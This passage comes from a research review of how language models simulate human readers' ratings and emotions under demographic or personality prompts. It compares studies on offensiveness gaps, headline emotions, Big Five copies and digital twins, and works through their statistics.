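When no group was named, all nine models came closer to White participants' ratings than to Black or Asian participants' ratings. Differences in the number of raters may explain part of this. Suppose six White people and one Black person rate a comment, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicted both groups' true averages exactly would still miss the average of the six White ratings by about 0.33 points and the single Black rating by about 0.80. Occhipinti, Piergentili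 and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, also found models closest to White annotators. When they matched the number of annotators, the gaps shrank but the order remained for most models, so the number of annotators does not fully explain the differences.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on about 43,000 ratings of offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. Eleven were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and twelve had further training to follow instructions. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from the matching group of readers. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls as the Wasserstein distance between them grows.

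A demographic profile improved the scores of ten of the eleven base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the profile lowered the average score by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 each for Asian annotators and for women. Larger models matched people better overall but did not benefit more from the profiles than smaller ones did.

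Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models move towards a stereotype. As evidence, they compare how far each profile shifts a model's average rating with how far the group differs from everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall mean, while their profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the mean, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

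These shifts combine the effect of naming a particular group with the effect of adding any profile at all. Subtracting one group's shift from another's removes the effect the profiles have in common. The next table shows these differences, calculated from the published figures and converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Gap between groups | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
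|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: Black minus White | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Offensiveness: Asian minus White | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Offensiveness: women minus men | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Politeness: Black minus White | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Politeness: Asian minus White | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Politeness: women minus men | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Intimacy: Black minus White | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
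| Intimacy: Asian minus White | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Intimacy: women minus men | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The instruction-tuned models exaggerate group differences in offensiveness ratings. Their gap between Black and White annotators is one and a half times the real one, and they add a gap between women and men that hardly exists among people. But they reproduce two other gaps almost exactly, including the one between Asian and White annotators on politeness. Occhipinti and colleagues count that case as a failure because the Asian profile raised the models' ratings, while Asian annotators rate below the mean. The White profile raised the ratings even more, so the models still ranked the two groups in the correct order.

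Both kinds of model get the order of Black and White annotators wrong on politeness. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) supports the finding of a difference on offensiveness, as it links polarised toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examines.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their choice of measure. Fröhling and colleagues counted any consistent departure from the model's usual answers as variety, a standard almost any persona prompt meets. Sarumi and colleagues compared agreement among personas with agreement among people and found that the two did not match.

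A model's average rating without a profile also matters, because if it is too high or too low, a good profile can look harmful and a useless one can look helpful. Suppose a model rates comments 0.4 points too high on average, and a group rates them 0.2 points higher than everyone else does. Without a profile, the model's ratings are 0.2 points too high for that group. A profile that correctly adds 0.2 points makes them 0.4 points too high, which doubles the error even though the model now reproduces the group difference exactly.

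The results of Occhipinti and colleagues fit this explanation. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the model's score fell, with a correlation of −0.93. On politeness, the models' ratings started far too low, at 0.38 against a human mean of 0.58, and profiles that raised them usually improved the score. Researchers who tested only politeness could have taken this improvement as evidence that demographic prompts work, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average.

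The results also differ between models. Mistral's and Qwen's ratings of anti-Black posts moved in opposite directions, and base models lowered their offensiveness ratings where instruction-tuned ones often raised them. Many of these models are small or several years old, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

Yuan and colleagues found too much variation and Sarumi and colleagues too little, probably because their prompts described people in different ways. An MBTI prompt describes a temperament, such as "enthusiastic, imaginative, and warm", which a model can act out in response to every tweet. Demographic prompts, such as the nationality prompts in CoRE, give few clues about behaviour. To test this explanation, a researcher would need to give one model both kinds of description for the same people and the same posts.

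### Simulated feelings about true and false headlines

In an experiment from October 2026, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) studied emotional reactions to news headlines. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* describes how they took 300 false and 300 true headlines from two fact-checking websites and told four models to pretend to be one of twelve people, such as a 25-year-old Black man or a 60-year-old White woman. The personas combined two ages, two sexes and three races. For each headline, the model chose one of three answers on each of six scales, such as happy, neutral or unhappy, and calm, neutral or angry.

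The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Because the order of the options can affect a model's choice, the researchers ran each prompt with the options in all six orders and kept an answer only if the model chose it at least four times. They also repeated the experiment with each headline labeled as confirmed true or confirmed false.

Across all models, scales and conditions, 84 comparisons between Black and White personas were statistically significant, and in 82 of them the model gave the Black persona more negative feelings. For false headlines without a label, the median odds ratio was 0.64, so if a White persona gave a positive answer half the time, an otherwise identical Black persona would do so about 39 per cent of the time. The effects of sex (0.80 for women) and age (0.84 for 60-year-olds) were smaller and less consistent.

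The models seem to attach more negative feelings to Black personas whatever the news is about. Some headlines concern racism or policing, which might well trouble Black readers more, so two of the researchers identified the 42 of the 600 headlines that were about race, immigration or policing. The difference was just as large on the other 558, with a median odds ratio of 0.59 compared with 0.61.

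Labelling a false headline as false made the responses of three of the four models much more positive when they had no persona. With personas, the label widened the racial gap on five of six scales for GPT-5.4 mini and on three for Nemotron. For Claude, it narrowed or reversed the gap. With the label, Claude's twelve personas gave differing answers on fewer than ten of the 300 headlines on four of the scales.

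The study didn't collect Black, White and Asian readers' emotional reactions to these headlines, so its results are evidence only about the models. They can't show whether the gap is too large, too small or in the wrong direction compared with real readers. AlDahoul and colleagues make the same point and propose equal treatment of personas as a goal for products, not as a description of real readers. The POPQUORN results are a reason for caution because models exaggerated the difference between Black and White annotators on offensiveness and reversed it on politeness.

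### From the group to the person

Even a simulation that reproduced every group average would say little about individual readers. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that mocks old politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness from 1 to 5:

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
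| Women | 1, 1, 3, 5 | 2.5 | 1.66 |

Men and women both averaged 2.5, but every man's rating was within half a point of that average, while the women's ratings differed from it by 1.5 points on average. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave a rating of 1 a probability of 84 per cent. That prediction fits two of the four women but would badly misrepresent the one who answered 5.

Even when groups are large, knowing a reader's group may barely improve predictions of their ratings. Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.28 points higher than White annotators on average. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen Black reader will find a comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White reader only about 58 per cent of the time. Under the same assumption, and with groups of equal size, knowing a reader's group reduces the typical prediction error by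 about 1 per cent. The group average is still the best guess when nothing else is known, but a persona prompt exaggerates the difference if it makes a model predict that a particular reader is offended because Black readers give slightly higher ratings on average.

A related mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to assume that a pattern between groups also holds between individuals. If towns with more pensioners rate a post as more offensive, pensioners aren't necessarily more easily offended, because the younger people in those towns might be the ones who object. Hu and Collier mention this fallacy among the concerns about persona prompts. They add that people form their identity from both individual and group characteristics, while researchers mostly have facts about groups.

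Training a model on human ratings does not solve this. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned language models to predict individual annotators' ratings and found that the models learned little meaningful connection between demographic characteristics and ratings. An annotator's past ratings are more useful, as they were for the British news readers in iNews, because they also reflect how that person differs from others of the same age, sex and race.

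## Simulated copies of real participants: how large the trait effects come out

Researchers can measure how much a model exaggerates a trait's effect by simulating each participant in a human study. They give the model the participant's trait scores and ask it the same questions. The simulated and real samples then have the same mix of traits, so researchers can compare the size of each trait's effect directly. Few of these studies ask about feelings. Most ask participants to judge headlines, rate advice or answer surveys, so they are only indirect evidence about reader emotion.

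### Feelings about an unfair division

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured emotion. It simulated 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults who had played a game about fairness. In each of 60 rounds, the participant saw how one player had divided 30 points with another, with splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. The participant rated their own valence and arousal from −100 to 100, chose whether to give up between 0 and 9 of their own ten points to wipe out the divider's earnings, and rated their feelings again. Participants were reacting to a short description of an event, which is simpler than a news story.

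Each copy received one participant's age, sex and results on five measures: sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, concern for others' earnings, depression and autistic traits. None of these is a Big Five trait, although emotional reactivity overlaps with neuroticism. The models were 2024 and 2025 versions of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

After unfair divisions, the copies' valence ratings were on average 19 to 48 points lower than people's. The o3-mini copies' ratings were also 21 points higher than people's after fair divisions, so the gap between their fair and unfair ratings was about 46 points larger than people's. GPT-3.5's ratings were lower than people's by similar amounts after fair divisions (46 points) and unfair ones (40 points), so its ratings were lower in general, but unfairness did not lower them more than it lowered people's.

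In three of the four models, feelings were also too closely linked to actions. Among people, the correlation between valence and punishing an unfair divider was only −0.19 once the cost was taken into account. It was −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. Squaring these correlations shows that valence accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in punishment among people and 53 per cent among o3-mini's copies. Part of this link may come from asking about feelings, which made people punish more often and had a larger effect on every model except o3-mini.

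Liu and colleagues also ran each model 1,017 times without a description. They report that the descriptions brought the relation between emotion and behaviour closer to the human one, but they don't say in the main text by how much. They appear to compare overall patterns. If so, the result would be the same if every copy were paired with the wrong participant, so it can't show that a copy's emotional responses match those of its original. The main results also don't show whether the difference between emotionally reactive and calmer people is the same size in their copies.

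### Emotional posts about two news events

In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) also studied emotion, but they used 537 invented Americans and Canadians instead of copies of real participants. GPT-4o-mini played each person and wrote social media posts about two events from 2022: the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, and the launch of the 988 suicide hotline. A classifier then scored the emotions in the posts.

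The researchers drew each person's Big Five scores at random from national distributions and converted them into baseline emotions with fixed weights. For example, neuroticism had a weight of 0.6 for negative emotions. With traits scored from 0 to 1, someone who scored 0.8 on neuroticism started with 0.18 more fear than someone who scored 0.5. Some prompts included these baseline emotions, and the fullest prompt included emotions adjusted for the event. Any link between neuroticism and fear in the posts therefore partly reflects the weights the researchers chose.

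The human data couldn't correct those weights because they contain no personality scores. The data are counts of Facebook reactions to links about the two events, grouped by age, sex and politics. The simulation reproduced some of the age differences, with older people expressing less anger about *Roe v. Wade* and more sadness about the hotline. It reproduced the political differences less well. On Facebook, right-leaning users chose "Angry" less often and "Haha" more often than left-leaning users, while the right-leaning personas mainly expressed less emotion of any kind.

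Marigliano and colleagues conclude that the simulation exaggerated polarisation over *Roe v. Wade* but varied too little among older and very conservative personas. They also found that the personas expressed too little anger. Adding psychological details to the prompt made this worse, lowering anger about the ruling from 0.23 to 0.10 while raising fear from 0.06 to 0.46. Facebook has no reaction for fear, so comparing the simulation with Facebook reactions can't show whether that much fear was realistic.

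### Big Five copies judging headlines

The clearest comparison of trait effects comes from a study of accuracy judgements rather than emotional reactions. *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2025) simulated 336 Americans who had rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines from 1 to 4. Each simulated copy received one participant's answers to a 30-statement Big Five questionnaire. The outcome is discernment, the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones.

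The table compares people with copies made by GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.2, with the questionnaire in the plain five-point format. Each slope is the change in discernment, in points, when one trait rises by one point and the other four stay the same.

| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, people | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.35 |
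| Correlation, copies | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.53 |
| Slope, people | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Slope, copies | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |

The copies reproduced the direction of the correlations with discernment for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They also showed strong correlations for extraversion and neuroticism, neither of which correlated significantly with discernment among people. The other three GPT-4o settings gave similar results. GPT-3.5's correlations were much weaker, and with the plain format, only the correlation for extraversion was significant.

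The correlations make the copies' trait effects look far too large, but the slopes do not. Openness has a higher correlation among the copies than among people and a much smaller slope. Both can be true because the copies' discernment scores vary less:

slope = standardised slope × SD of discernment / SD of the trait

The standardised slopes follow from the published correlations, including those between the traits. For openness, they are about 0.38 for people and 0.34 for the copies. The trait's standard deviation (SD) is the same for both, so the ratio of the SDs of discernment is

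(0.14 / 0.34) / (0.24 / 0.38) ≈ 0.65

The variance of the copies' scores is therefore about 42 per cent of the human variance (0.65²). Based on the same correlations, the five traits together explain about 18 per cent of the variance among people and 63 per cent among the copies. The next table combines these figures, with the total human variance set to 100.

| | Due to the traits | Everything else | Total |
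|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4o copies | 26 | 16 | 42 |

The part due to the traits is about 1.4 times as large as it should be, but the traits' share of the variance is inflated mostly because the copies vary too little apart from the traits. Even if the copies had reproduced the trait part exactly, the traits would still explain 18 / (18 + 16), or 53 per cent, of their variance. These figures are approximate because they rely on rounded correlations and slopes.

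The combined effect of the traits is too large among the copies, even though the slope for openness is too small, because the traits don't offset one another as they do among the real participants. In this sample, more open people also tend to be more extraverted, and because openness goes with better discernment and extraversion with worse, the two effects partly cancel. Among the copies, every trait that people generally consider desirable either goes with better discernment or makes no difference.

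The copies reproduced the correlation between openness and discernment, but for a different reason. More open people had better discernment mainly because they rated false headlines lower, by 0.16 points for each point of openness. The copies' ratings of false headlines fell by only 0.01 points, while their ratings of true headlines rose by 0.13, compared with 0.08 for people.

Pratelli and Petrocchi compare the two sets of correlations using cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size, so doubling all the copies' correlations would not change the score. Most settings scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on the three traits that mattered among people, but only 0.51 to 0.70 on all five.

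### Believing and sharing false claims

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found a much larger inflation of explained variance. This study did not measure emotions either. In three surveys, 1,571 Americans and South Koreans said how much they believed several false claims and how willing they were to share them. The models received each person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and information about the people they discuss such topics with, but no Big Five scores.

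| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variance in belief explained, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variance in belief explained, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Variance in sharing explained, people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
| Variance in sharing explained, simulated | 86% | 75% | 58% |

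People sometimes share a claim they doubt, perhaps because it is funny or shows which side they are on. The simulated people's willingness to share a claim almost always matched their belief in it. The researchers asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts, so a model couldn't repeat its first answer and must have drawn nearly the same conclusion from the same profile twice.

The method probably enlarges these figures, partly because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before the analysis, while each human answer came from one person. Suppose the profile explains 30 per cent of the variance in each model's answers, and the rest is unrelated across ten models. Averaging divides the unrelated part by ten, so the profile explains 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 81 per cent, of the variance in the average. Real models make some of the same errors, so the effect would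 be smaller, but it could still be large.

The example prompt also told the model to answer "Based ONLY on the profile". A model that follows this instruction should produce answers that the profile largely explains. The researchers reordered the profile and replaced detailed answers with summary scores, and the results barely changed. They do not report removing the instruction.

Neither feature explains why the models used some parts of the profile and ignored others. Among people, attitudes and discussion networks both helped predict belief and sharing. In the simulations, attitudes such as trust in science were the main predictors, and removing the network information from the regression made little or no difference.

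### Pupils' ratings of feedback

Trait prompts can bring a model's ratings closer to people's without making it better at predicting what people prefer. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 321 Japanese high-school pupils who had answered biology questions and received written feedback. The pupils rated the feedback from 1 to 3 on six qualities, such as how easy it was to understand, so the ratings measure opinions about a text rather than emotions.

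The first experiment compared group averages. The models rated each piece of feedback either without a personality description or with the Big Five profiles of 20 randomly chosen pupils. The table shows the results across 36 averages, one for each combination of quality and type of feedback.

| Model | Error, without → with traits | Rank correlation, without → with traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.39 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.63 |
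| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.36 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.56 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.27 → 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.06 → 0.16 |

The profiles reduced the error of all six models, but rank correlation improved for only three and worsened for the other three. With only 36 averages, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

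As with iNews, the descriptions may have reduced the errors by correcting the overall level of the ratings. In a related test without profiles, the models' average ratings differed from the pupils' by at least a point in 387 cases and were too positive in 372 of them.

In a second experiment, Furuhashi and colleagues gave the models each pupil's profile and compared the models' ratings with that pupil's. The correlations were often only about 0.1. Adding six of the pupil's earlier ratings raised the correlation for every model, to 0.48 at best, which agrees with the iNews results on past ratings.

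### Digital twins with hundreds of answers

Five trait scores leave out most of what makes people different, so a longer description might solve the problem. A model given a very detailed description of one real person is often called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and asked their twins the same questions. Few of the 164 outcomes concern emotions; most are attitudes, judgements and choices, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

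The table shows how much the description helped GPT-4.1. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's length. The correlation is between people and their twins on each outcome, averaged over outcomes.

| Description | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

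The full description improved the correlation but hardly improved accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, and a model given the full description predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the full description puts the two people in the right order. In the actual data, the correlation for lack of control rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. This outcome resembles the dominance scale for emotions, but the researchers chose it because the contrast between correlation and accuracy was unusually sharp.

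The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without any description (an average difference of 17.5 per cent of the scale) than to those of the people they copied (25.2 per cent). Using other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The highest correlation in any version was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

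Twins can do much better when the test questions resemble the ones whose answers the model was given. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a long-running German household survey. It gave three open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and tested the models on 183 other questions from the survey. Given each person's full set of answers, Qwen3-30B reached a correlation of 0.59, up from 0.30 with only basic demographic facts.

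The difference from 0.2 probably comes more from the questions than the models, since Qwen3-30B is small. The researchers divided the survey's questions at random between the description and the test. A person's answers about work, housing and migration probably predict their other answers on those topics fairly well. Only about 4 per cent of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Predicting someone's reaction to an unfamiliar story is more like the task in Peng and colleagues' study.

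### Copies that describe themselves

A simpler test is whether a model can use a personality description to fill in a personality questionnaire. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the true Big Five scores of 125 Facebook users and had them answer 60 statements to match. GPT-4 did this most consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with seven or eight billion parameters, were less convincing, even though the prompt contained the scores they had to reproduce.

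Their main experiment gave the models people's posts instead of their scores, and the answers were often generic. When GPT-4 answered one statement at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, while Gemma and Llama had an error of 0.47 without seeing any posts. Most of these users were very open, so a model that describes everyone as open will usually be nearly right. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Di Cursi and colleagues found similar failures at the extremes of other traits.

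A model that answers a personality questionnaire as a given person would may not behave like that person. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour on tasks measuring tendencies such as risk-taking. Trait prompts changed the self-descriptions in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour. The models' self-reported traits also did not reliably predict their behaviour.

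A simulated reader's emotion rating is also a self-description. A model told that it is anxious can easily report more fear about a headline, just as it can agree that it worries a lot, without working out what an anxious person would find threatening in that headline. A model can therefore show large trait effects on ratings but weak effects on behaviour, and neither result shows that it can predict how a particular person will react to a particular text.

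### Possible causes of overshoot and flattening

Some flattening is unavoidable if a model gives its best guess for each person. In the headline study, the traits explained 18 per cent of the variance among people. Perfect guesses based only on those traits would have a standard deviation of √0.18, or 42 per cent of the human one, and the traits would explain all of their variance. More generally, for the best possible guesses:

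SD of the guesses / SD of the real answers = correlation between them

To be as accurate as possible, a twin whose guesses correlate at 0.2 with people's answers should therefore vary only a fifth as much as people do. Little variation and a high explained variance do not prove that a model is wrong about personality, but they are still faults in a simulated audience, which needs a realistic range of reactions.

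However, a model making best guesses from the true effects of the traits would not have given neurotic copies worse discernment, because neuroticism made almost no difference to people's discernment. Its guesses would also have centred on the human average. The copies' averages differed from the human ones by 0.35 standard deviations, so the model's answers were shifted partly towards its own default.

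Measurement error could make the copies' trait effects look too large even if the model were right. People sometimes misread a statement or tick the wrong box. Such a mistake doesn't change how they judge headlines, but it can change how their copy does, because the answer is part of the copy's personality description. Errors in questionnaires therefore weaken trait effects among people but not among copies. Suppose that 80 per cent of the variance in the trait scores and 70 per cent of that in discernment were reliable. The traits would then explain roughly 0.18 / (0.80 × 0.70), or 32 per cent, of the reliable variance in discernment among people, which is still only about half of the 63 per cent found among GPT-4o's copies. Testing the same people twice would show how large this correction should be.

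The prompt may suggest that the traits ought to matter, because a description that contains only personality scores gives the model no other basis for distinguishing people. To test this, researchers could add true but unrelated facts about each person, or tell the model that personality usually has a small effect. If the slopes shrank, the prompt's wording would be partly responsible for their size.

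The models may also have learned exaggerated links from their training text. Choi and colleagues examined 42,583 explanations that models wrote for their answers, which often mentioned trust in science and political leaning but rarely discussion networks. They also found 187 passages in open training data that linked misinformation to characteristics in the profiles, such as health literacy. This is weak evidence about causes, because a written explanation may not show how a model reached its answer, and the open data may not match what every tested model was trained on. But learned links would explain why attitudes gained influence while networks lost it, whereas averaging, or an instruction to use only the profile, should have strengthened both.

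Peng and colleagues similarly found that their twins strongly preferred the default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same tendency. The models seem to have reproduced a published result without being able to apply it to a new case. This is another reason for studies of reader emotions to use new texts and to include traits whose effects are not widely known.

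Another possible cause is that the models treat desirable characteristics as if they went together. GPT-4o's headline copies fit this explanation, since all five traits correlated about equally strongly with their discernment. The twins' answers also correlated less with people's answers on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Researchers could test this explanation directly by describing the same trait in flattering, neutral and unflattering words. If the model's ratings changed with the wording, its trait effects would partly be reactions to praise and criticism.

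Training a model to be a helpful assistant may also contribute. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite research by Binz and colleagues in which post-training made models from several families behave less like people. Two results from earlier sections suggest that this training affects overshoot more than flattening. Instruction-tuned models exaggerated the gap between Black and White annotators' offensiveness ratings, while base models came close to the real gap. In CoRE, a small model varied too little within each emotion even before instruction tuning. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the distinction is tentative. Comparing base and tuned versions of one model on the same matched participants would test it properly.
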